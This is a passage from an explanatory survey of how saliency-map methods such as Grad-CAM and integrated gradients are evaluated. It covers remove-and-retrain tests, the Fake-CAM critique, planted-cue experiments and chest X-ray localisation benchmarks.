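
The main objection to these scores is that confidence may fall because an image with pixels removed is unlike the training images, whichever pixels were removed. The same objection led Sundararajan and colleagues to turn to axioms.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. When a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures were replaced with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information needed to label them, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

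### ROAR: retrain after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

Hooker and colleagues removed 10% to 90% of the pixels from images in ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). The table shows accuracy in percent after they removed the top 90%. Lower accuracy is better, because it means the map highlighted pixels that a new network needs.

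| Pixels ranked by | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random choice | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with integrated gradients | 14.93 | 27.81 | 29.41 |

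At this level, all three basic methods did worse than random choice. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 29 points for random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did clearly best. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions for 15 noisy copies of each picture, and VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions instead. Squaring alone brought the basic methods only slightly above random.

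Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but other researchers did, using CIFAR-10's small images. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that Grad-CAM was among the best methods and that integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying completeness and sensitivity. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM again did well, while removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest did not lower accuracy until 70% of the image's pixels were gone.

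ROAR takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets. Some of those datasets were for a companion test that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them. The pruning study needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods, which was too many to repeat on ImageNet.

More fundamentally, ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. For the network that recognises ducks by the water around them, a correct map highlights the water. If a tester removes the water, a new network can learn to recognise the duck itself. Accuracy then stays high, and the correct map gets a poor score.

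The same problem affects the synthetic data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. Only 4 of its 16 features carried information about the label, and all 16 contained noise from a shared source. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the informative features had been removed first. With retraining, it held steady until they started removing the informative features, which Hooker and colleagues count as a success.

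But the original model uses the other 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so its predictions fail when they are removed. A model retrained without them can still predict the label, because the remaining four features are enough to separate the label from the noise. ROAR thus measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which may not reflect what the original network used.

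### ROAD: fill the holes instead

Retraining also lets the new network use the positions of the removed pixels as an extra cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a task in which the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so the removed pixels are on the same side, and the retrained network can infer the class from their position.

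To measure this effect, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which show the positions of the pixels a method selected but none of the picture itself. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with some methods' masks, compared with 85% for full pictures.

They describe the bias with mutual information I, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the picture after removal:

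I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the tester wants to measure. I(C; M) is the information in the shape of the mask, and I(C; M | x′) is the information the mask adds once the altered picture is known. If the tester fills every hole with the same colour, the network can detect exactly where the holes are, so the last term is zero and all of I(C; M) counts toward the left side.

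Their alternative is ROAD, short for "remove and debias", which fills in the missing pixels so that they are hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where missing pixels touch, ROAD solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averages. ROAD does not retrain the network.

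Rong and colleagues checked this on eight methods, all based on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. A good map should do well whether the tester removes the highest-ranked pixels first, which should make accuracy fall quickly, or the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should make it fall slowly. The table gives rank correlations between the method rankings produced by different versions of the test.

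| Versions compared | Single colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The way removed pixels were filled in also changed how the methods ranked. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and the network was retrained, the version of integrated gradients averaged with SmoothGrad was the worst of four variants with a single fill colour and the best with neighbour averages. Some of the poor results in ROAR may therefore come from masks that revealed the class. Random masks contain no information about the class, so random removal has an advantage in the comparison.

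Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer necessary. Evaluating one method without retraining took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. But agreement between versions of a test doesn't show that any of them measures faithfulness, since they could share a bias. Averaging neighbours also assumes that nearby pixels are similar, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this restricts ROAD to images.

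### Both tests favour blurry maps

Averaging the neighbouring pixels restores an isolated missing pixel almost perfectly, but it can't restore a large missing region such as a head. Removing scattered pixels therefore erases much less information than removing the same number in one block. Retraining has a similar weakness, because a new network can often recognise an object from the pixels left between small holes.

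Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, using two kinds of mask that contained no information about the network. After retraining, the network's accuracy was 71.0% when they removed a random half of the pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single randomly placed rectangle covering half the picture.

They then blurred the maps from several methods before running the tests. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD. Blurring can't add information about the network to a map, so they conclude that a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more informative map. They also construct a case in which a processing step erases all information about the network and still improves the ROAR score.

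The better score from blurring may sometimes be justified, because averaging can make a noisy ranking more usable without adding information to it. That justification does not apply to the random rectangle.

For Grad-CAM, the effect of blurring was inconclusive, which Song and colleagues attribute to the low resolution of its maps. These maps are already smooth, which gives Grad-CAM an advantage in every ROAR comparison with finer maps. The 2021 CIFAR-10 study supports this explanation. It tested whether smoothness was helping Grad-CAM by smoothing the maps from its own method, which then performed about as well as Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM's lead over integrated gradients in these tests is therefore weak evidence that its maps are more faithful.

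### Fake-CAM

The average drop has a simpler flaw. The easiest way to preserve the network's confidence is to hide nothing. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with Fake-CAM, a map that is 0 in the top-left corner and 1 everywhere else, regardless of the picture, class or network. The table shows results in percent for VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Arrows show whether higher or lower is better.

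| | Average drop ↓ | Increase in confidence ↑ | Deletion ↓ | Insertion ↑ | ADCC ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 53.52 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 4.09 | 11.59 | 14.95 | 46.29 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 81.66 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 0.01 |

Fake-CAM has by far the best results on the first two scores. Its increase-in-confidence score of 45.51% is roughly what we would expect from chance, since hiding one corner changes the probability very slightly, up about as often as down. Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested, but Score-CAM had a better increase-in-confidence score on two of them.

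The deletion test identifies Fake-CAM as a poor explanation more reliably than the insertion test does. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM gets a much better insertion score than Grad-CAM, even though nearly all the pixels in Fake-CAM's map have the same saliency value, so their order is arbitrary.

As a replacement, Poppi and colleagues propose ADCC, the harmonic mean of three quantities between 0 and 1:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)]

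Coherency is the correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, between a picture's map and the map the same method makes for the masked picture. Complexity measures how much of the picture the map highlights. Fake-CAM highlights almost everything, so its complexity is close to 1 and its ADCC is close to 0.

ADCC gives Fake-CAM a low score, but a slightly better fake could score well, because neither coherency nor complexity measures whether the network used the highlighted region. Suppose a program highlights the same central disc in every picture, which gives it a coherency of 1. If the disc covers 40% of the picture and the average drop is 30%, its ADCC is 73%, compared with Grad-CAM's 53.52% on VGG-16. The 30% drop is only an assumption, but it is plausible because ImageNet's objects are usually near the centre.

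### Different scores, different winners

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined the scores used to evaluate saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. Using one CIFAR-10 classifier, four saliency methods and an edge detector, they removed up to 100 of each picture's 1,024 pixels, one at a time.

When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, the best method depended on the fill colour. Gradient times input was best with the average colour, and SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, was best with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the ranking reversed, with the edge detector among the best methods and gradient times input last. The edge detector did well without using the network because it gives low values to areas of even colour, and filling those areas with the average colour erases little that the network needs.

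Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a score ranked the methods in the same order from one picture to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

They also found that, for SHAP's maps, the loss of confidence from removing the highest-ranked pixels first had a correlation of 0.77 with the loss from removing the lowest-ranked first. A large loss is good in the first test and bad in the second, so maps that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The likely reason is that the model loses confidence on some pictures whichever pixels are removed, so part of each score reflects the picture rather than the map.

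Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied a single network and did not show that every such score is unreliable. They recommend using several scores and finding out why they differ.

### How researchers used the scores in 2026

Many applied papers report no removal test. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) note in *AgroVisNet* that work on diagnosing crop diseases presents selected heatmaps without measuring how well they agree with experts' markings.

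Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, tested their maps more thoroughly. Their small network recognises 38 hand signs, and they scored its maps on 200 pictures:

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop ↓ | 53.71% | 97.40% | not measured |
| Increase in confidence ↑ | 7.50% | 0.50% | not measured |
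| Deletion ↓ | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Insertion ↑ | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |

They conclude that the network relies on the highlighted region, and that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method. The comparison with random pixels only partly supports the first conclusion, because any compact map can easily do better than scattered pixels. In pictures of hand signs, a fixed spot in the middle of the image might also do better.

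Ahmed and Syfullah found a smaller average drop for Grad-CAM than for Grad-CAM++, while Poppi and colleagues found the reverse on all six of their networks. Fu and colleagues' confidence test also put Grad-CAM++ first. The size of the highlighted area may explain the disagreement. Ahmed and Syfullah describe their Grad-CAM++ maps as tightly confined to the fingers, while their Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and a little more. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ highlighted more, with a complexity of 26% on VGG-16 compared with 16% for Grad-CAM. In both studies, the method that left more of the picture visible had the smaller drop, as we would expect from the Fake-CAM results.

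In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) asked whether explanations become more faithful as a network improves. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny on ten sets of 80 ImageNet classes each. They evaluated the networks trained on three of those sets, each at ten stages of training, which gave 90 model states with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They tested Grad-CAM and CRAFT, which breaks activations down into visual concepts and scores the importance of each.

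Faithfulness correlation, which compares importance scores with the change in the prediction after removal, showed no consistent trend with accuracy for either method. Two other measures, based on removing the most important concepts with and without retraining, rose with accuracy for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny but not for VGG-16. Göller and colleagues computed these two only for CRAFT, so the increases are not evidence that Grad-CAM's maps improve with training.

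Göller and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the more complex architectures produce more faithful explanations. But a network that is right 80% of the time has far more accuracy to lose when pixels are removed than one that is right 10% of the time. Unless a score corrects for starting accuracy, it may rise during training even if the explanations do not improve.

### What a ranking can support

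Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Poppi and colleagues report an average drop of 66.42% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, while Cai ran a similar test of Grad-CAM on the same network and found a loss of only 22.7%. The choice of layer may account for much of the gap, since Cai took the activations just before the pooling. The gap is larger than most differences that papers report between methods.

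Within one study, a ranking is more informative if every method hides the same area, the order stays the same across several ways of filling the hidden pixels, and the controls include random blocks as well as random pixels. Song and colleagues also recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are. If one method still leads clearly, the result supports the limited claim that this network responds more strongly to losing the regions that this method selects. To find out whether those regions are the correct ones, researchers need networks for which they know in advance what evidence the network uses.

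An average over thousands of pictures is also a poor guide to any single heatmap, given how much the rankings in Tomsett and colleagues' study varied between pictures. A doctor or engineer who has to rely on one map can test it directly by covering the highlighted region in several ways, then covering other regions of the same size and shape. If the prediction changes equally in both cases, the highlighted region matters no more to the prediction than the others.

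## Do the maps find evidence planted in a known place?

Researchers who control a network's training data know, at least roughly, what a correct map should highlight. They usually plant a cue, such as a white square in every training picture of one class. After training, they measure accuracy with and without the cue to confirm that the network relies on it, and then check whether the maps highlight it.

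Overlap scores assume that the network uses the marked object. A planted-cue test instead uses the network's accuracy to check whether it relies on the planted cue. If the network recognises ducks by the water, a map that highlights the water is correct. The accuracy check is essential because, as *Do Explanations Explain?* by Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues points out, a network may not learn the feature that the designers of an artificial dataset intended.

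### A marker in the corner

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, gives a simple example. A small network learned to tell cats from automobiles using 300 CIFAR-10 pictures of each. A second network learned from the same pictures, but with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner of every automobile picture. The table shows how often each map's highest value fell inside the square, which covers 2.4% of the picture.

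| Training | Test pictures | Accuracy | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without marker | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| With marker | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| With marker | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The first row shows that neither map peaks on a white square just because it is conspicuous. The second row shows that both methods find the marker when the network relies on it.

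The last row is harder to interpret because the clean pictures have no marker to highlight. One reading is that the network still relies on that corner. Its accuracy fell to 63% without the marker, so the corner's contents strongly affect the prediction. Birchfield takes this view and considers Grad-CAM the more trustworthy method here because averaging the gradients smooths out pixel-level noise.

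The other reading is that Grad-CAM was wrong to highlight the corner. Its maps are supposed to show evidence for a class, and a missing marker can't provide any. Where a feature map is zero, that map adds nothing to the heatmap, whatever its weight. So if the heatmap peaks in the corner, some filter must have responded to something else there, such as bright sky or the edge of the picture. The highlight is correct only if that response raised the class score.

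The network's design somewhat supports the first reading. It ends in global pooling, and if the pooling takes an average, Grad-CAM's values just before it are proportional to each position's contribution to the score. A direct test would be to cover that corner in clean pictures and see whether the score changes more than when another corner is covered. It would also help to know how often the first network's maps peak in that corner on clean pictures.

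### The same dog in two networks

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) compared networks trained on the same pictures for different tasks. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, at random positions in ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, and made 1,000 pictures of each combination. One ResNet-50 learned to name the object and another to name the scene. Guessing would be right 10% of the time on either task.

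| | Whole picture | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object network | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Scene network | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

A good map should therefore highlight the dog much more strongly for the object network than for the scene network. Yang and Kim measured the difference between the two networks' average attributions inside the object's outline. A method that gave every pixel zero would score zero on this measure, even though it would never highlight an irrelevant dog.

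Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the heatmap methods, ahead of the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Only TCAV did better. It tests whether a user-chosen concept, such as "dog", affects a class score, and doesn't make a heatmap.

They also varied the dog's importance gradually by training ten scene networks. The first network's training set had a dog in every picture of one kind of scene, the second's had dogs in two kinds, and so on up to all ten. Pictures of bamboo forests had a dog in all ten training sets. When at most six kinds of scene had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When seven or more did, removing it changed accuracy by at most 2 points. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this decline in importance, while the attributions from the other heatmap methods changed much less.

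Two further tests checked for false positives. The first gave the scene network the same scene with and without a dog. The dog is less useful to this network than the scenery it covers, so the attribution to that region should fall when the dog is added. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed this test most often.

In the second test, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog's pixels until adding the dog barely changed any of the network's class scores. Most methods still gave the region a much higher attribution when the dog was added, in over 80% of pictures, but Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did not. Integrated gradients clearly highlighted the dog, which Yang and Kim explain by the fact that it multiplies gradients by pixel values.

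However, the scoring puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions. Suppose one pixel of the dog raises the model's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Integrated gradients can correctly assign 5 and −5, which add up to the dog's total effect of zero. Dropping the −5 leaves a total of 5, which looks like a false positive.

### Patches made from the network itself

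Khakzar and colleagues did not train a network on planted cues. They took a trained ImageNet classifier and searched for patches of pixels that affected its scores in a chosen way. To test whether a map ignores irrelevant features, they placed two patches on a background of random noise. The first patch, f, raised the score of class a. They optimised the second, n, to raise the score of class b while keeping these two quantities close to zero:

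[Sₐ(f, n) − Sₐ(f)]² and [Sₐ(n) − Sₐ(no patch)]²

Here Sₐ is the score for class a with the listed patches present. Patch n then has almost no effect on class a, whether or not f is present, so patch n should not be highlighted in a map for class a. In practice, removing a patch that should have had no effect still changed the output by about 7% on average.

Three other tests used similar patches:

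- **Two classes, two patches:** each patch supports one class, so the highlight should move when the user asks about the other class.
- **Two classes, one patch:** the patch supports only one class, so only that class's map should highlight it.
- **Two sufficient patches:** either patch alone produces the full score, so both should get credit.

Lower is better in the first three columns of the table, and higher is better in the last.

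| Method | Irrelevant patch | Two classes, two patches | Two classes, one patch | Two sufficient patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.845 | −0.571 |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |

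Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. It did best on the first two tests, but when either of two patches was sufficient, it usually highlighted only one, as its definition would suggest. Guided backpropagation did best on the last test, but only because it tends to highlight every patch, relevant or not.

Khakzar and colleagues did not test Eigen-CAM. Its map is the same whichever class is chosen, so it would score 1, the worst possible result, on both tests that compare two classes.

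The result for integrated gradients may seem to contradict the proof that it satisfies the dummy property. It does not, because the two use different definitions of irrelevance. The dummy property covers a feature that never affects the output at any value. Khakzar and colleagues required only that adding or removing the finished patch had no effect. Integrated gradients also passes through half-bright versions of the patch, which can affect the score. For example, let

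F(f, n) = f + 4fn(1 − n)

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Switching n between 0 and 1 never changes F, but at n = 1/2 the output doubles. Integrated gradients gives 5/3 to f and −2/3 to n, which add up to the output of 1. The Shapley value, which only switches features on and off, gives 1 to f and 0 to n.

Users who ask whether a patch matters usually mean the finished patch, and for that question the dummy property is a weaker guarantee than its name suggests.

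### Why does Grad-CAM do better here?

Grad-CAM beat integrated gradients on all of Yang and Kim's tests and on three of the four in Khakzar and colleagues' study, and nearly tied with it on the fourth. Both studies used ResNets, whose global average pooling gives Grad-CAM its most favourable conditions. Their results are not evidence about networks without it, such as the VGG-16 in the blind-zone experiment.

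The tests also concern whole regions, so a coarse map can show whether a large dog or patch mattered, and its lack of detail makes little difference. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that the small amount of attribution Grad-CAM gave the irrelevant patch may come from its low resolution. They also found that Grad-CAM++ did worse at earlier layers, where the grid is finer. Its score for the irrelevant patch rose from 0.45 at the last group of layers to between 0.82 and 0.91 at the three earlier groups.

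### Cues the user does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a much larger cue. They trained a small network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. The network then labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. They tested 15 methods, but not Grad-CAM.

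SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests, measured how closely each map matched an ideal one that highlighted only the background. Integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.70, and the plain gradient scored 0.62. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best in the remove-and-retrain test, scored only 0.06 and 0.08.

The ranking reversed when Adebayo and colleagues used a second reference, the ideal map weighted by each method's own map of the empty background. VarGrad came first with 0.98 and SmoothGrad-Squared second with 0.89. This second comparison mainly shows that a method's map of the background stays the same when an animal is added. So even when the cue is known, the ranking depends on how the researcher defines the correct map.

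In these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user does not know this. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs.

To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as reliant if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any cue or class. The table gives SSIM values for integrated gradients with the tag.

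| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, tagged pictures: map against the ideal map of the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal network, tagged pictures: map against the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Untagged pictures: reliant network's map against normal network's | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

For dog breeds, the maps matched the ideal map almost as well when the network ignored the tag as when it relied on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods raise false alarms. Guided backpropagation had the best scores in the first comparison, from 0.76 to 0.88, but also the highest in the second, from 0.61 to 0.81.

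SSIM may exaggerate the problem because it gives flat areas high scores, so a map that is dark almost everywhere scores well even if its few bright pixels are in the wrong place. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their scores with random noise, which has no flat areas. Even so, 0.79 and 0.77 are so close that this score hardly distinguishes the two dog networks.

The last row represents a user who has no tagged pictures. By Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ. But a user normally has only one network and can't make this comparison. Two normal networks with different starting weights might also produce maps that differ this much.

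With the blurred background, the methods did poorly even when the researchers knew about the cue. Adebayo and colleagues note that Yilun Zhou and co-workers had found the same weakness for inconspicuous cues in 2021, using datasets altered to control which features a network depends on. A heatmap shows only where the evidence is, so a user who sees the background highlighted can't tell whether the network responded to its colour, texture or blur.

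*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so their results do not settle how well it would do.

### Are planted cues too simple?

A white square is small, bright and always in the same place, and using it helps the network classify images. Natural cues often lack some of these properties. For example, Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Such a cue may slightly affect the whole picture rather than one part of it, in which case no heatmap could point to it.

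Some faults in the training data change the maps only slightly. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. The maps for these pictures closely resembled those from a network trained with the correct labels, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 across methods.

Networks may also rely only partly on a natural cue, alongside legitimate evidence, whereas the 2022 study required a cue that nearly determined the prediction. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that the results of current evaluations may not hold in real situations. It proposes a shared collection of carefully designed misleading datasets and faulty networks.

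Yang and Kim accept that a method that succeeds on their pictures may still fail on natural ones, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This is reasonable if the artificial test is easier. Khakzar and colleagues' test may not be, because their patches sit on random noise and look nothing like the photographs the network learned from. Khakzar and colleagues reply that an attribution should be correct for any input. That is a fair requirement for faithfulness, but a failure on noise does not show how often a method fails on photographs.

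Most of these experiments also used fairly small networks. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) examined whether larger networks give better-localised maps. They trained or fine-tuned eleven networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters on chest X-rays and photographs of pets, then compared maps from five methods with regions that people had marked.

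Size made a statistically significant difference in 42 of 90 comparisons between networks of the same family. The largest network scored best in only 11 of those, and most of the differences were small.

Because the networks had no planted cues, these scores measure localisation, not faithfulness. They also show how much the size of the marked region can affect whether Grad-CAM or integrated gradients scores higher. One of the scores is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that fall inside a marked region of K pixels, so a random ranking would score, on average, the region's share of the picture.

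| Dataset | Random ranking | Grad-CAM, ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients, ResNet-18 | Networks on which Grad-CAM scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.368 | 0.347 | 9 of 11 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.258 | 0.228 | 8 of 11 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 1 of 11 |

On the collapsed-lung X-rays, the marked region covers 709 pixels on average, fewer than the 1,024 pixels in one square of a ResNet's 7 by 7 grid. Grad-CAM can't outline something that small. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the low scores on these X-rays may mean the networks used misleading cues instead of the collapsed lung. Poor maps could also produce low scores, and without a planted cue, we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

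### Confirming a suspicion or finding a surprise

Someone who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can make maps of tagged pictures for the class that the tag usually accompanies, then check whether the maps highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this procedure for visible cues. It should include a comparison with a network that does not rely on the tag, because some methods highlight conspicuous objects whether or not the network uses them.

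Finding an unsuspected cue is much harder. The user has to come across a picture that contains it, make a map for the right class, and recognise the highlight as a problem. If 2% of the pictures have a tag, someone who looks at the maps for 50 random pictures has a 36% chance of seeing no tagged picture.

The results on Birchfield's clean pictures suggest one way Grad-CAM could help. Even a user who had never heard of the marker would notice that 92% of the maps peaked in the same empty corner, and this pattern would be worth investigating whether or not each map was correct. But it appeared only because the marker was always in the same place. A marker that moved from picture to picture would not produce it.

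The user could then test the suspicion without another heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues pasted the tag into pictures of other classes and counted how many predictions changed, which confirmed that their networks relied on the tag.

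## Do the maps help the people who use them?

People outside research see heatmaps largely in medicine, where doctors may see one next to a network's prediction. A map could help a doctor by marking the right place on a scan or by making the network's mistakes easier to notice. Researchers have tested the first mostly with chest X-rays and the second mostly with online workers.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

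*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion, which covers patches of the image one at a time. The networks' task was to detect ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, lung lesions, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

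Two radiologists outlined the findings to provide a reference. Three others outlined the same findings, because radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding they agreed on most, the overlap (IoU) between the two groups' outlines was only 0.72.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally located the findings best, so Saporta and colleagues compared that combination with the second group of radiologists. They measured overlap with the reference outlines and the hit rate. The hit rate is how often the map's brightest point, or the radiologist's chosen point, fell inside the outline. They left out findings that the network had missed. The table gives the results from the July 2022 revision of the preprint.

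| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Findings where it was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings where it was significantly better | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average gap | 26.6% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Gap for lung lesions, the widest | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |

Grad-CAM had the better overlap for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue). It did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. When an X-ray showed several instances of a finding, the map often covered them all with one large highlight.

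The network detected support devices almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, where 1 means that every X-ray with a device scores higher than every X-ray without one. Yet the brightest point of the map lay on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the map's coarse grid is the reason. The Grad-CAM map has 14 by 14 numbers, while the X-ray usually has about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each number covers a square roughly 143 pixels wide, far wider than a thin tube.

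The maps overlapped the outlines somewhat better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use with confident positive predictions. But this analysis included false alarms, which have no outline to overlap. If the network is less confident in its false alarms, that alone would produce some correlation.

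The journal version followed in October 2022. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented it as a warning that heatmaps may not be ready for clinical use.

### What an overlap score leaves open

A low score may mean that the map is wrong or that the network relied on another part of the image, as with the duck and the water. Saporta and colleagues call a bad map of a good network their nightmare scenario, because a hospital might then reject the network. They conclude that they can't tell from their results whether the networks or the maps were at fault.

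A medical imaging network may well rely on something other than the abnormality itself. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the lung. A faithful map would then highlight the tube, much of which may lie outside the radiologist's outline. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) gives this example as a limitation of its own overlap scores.

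Their study also shows why a fairly good score proves little. They averaged all the outlines in the training and validation data into one fixed map and used it for every X-ray, so the map did not depend on the network or the individual patient. They scored it with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the outline is brighter than every pixel outside it.

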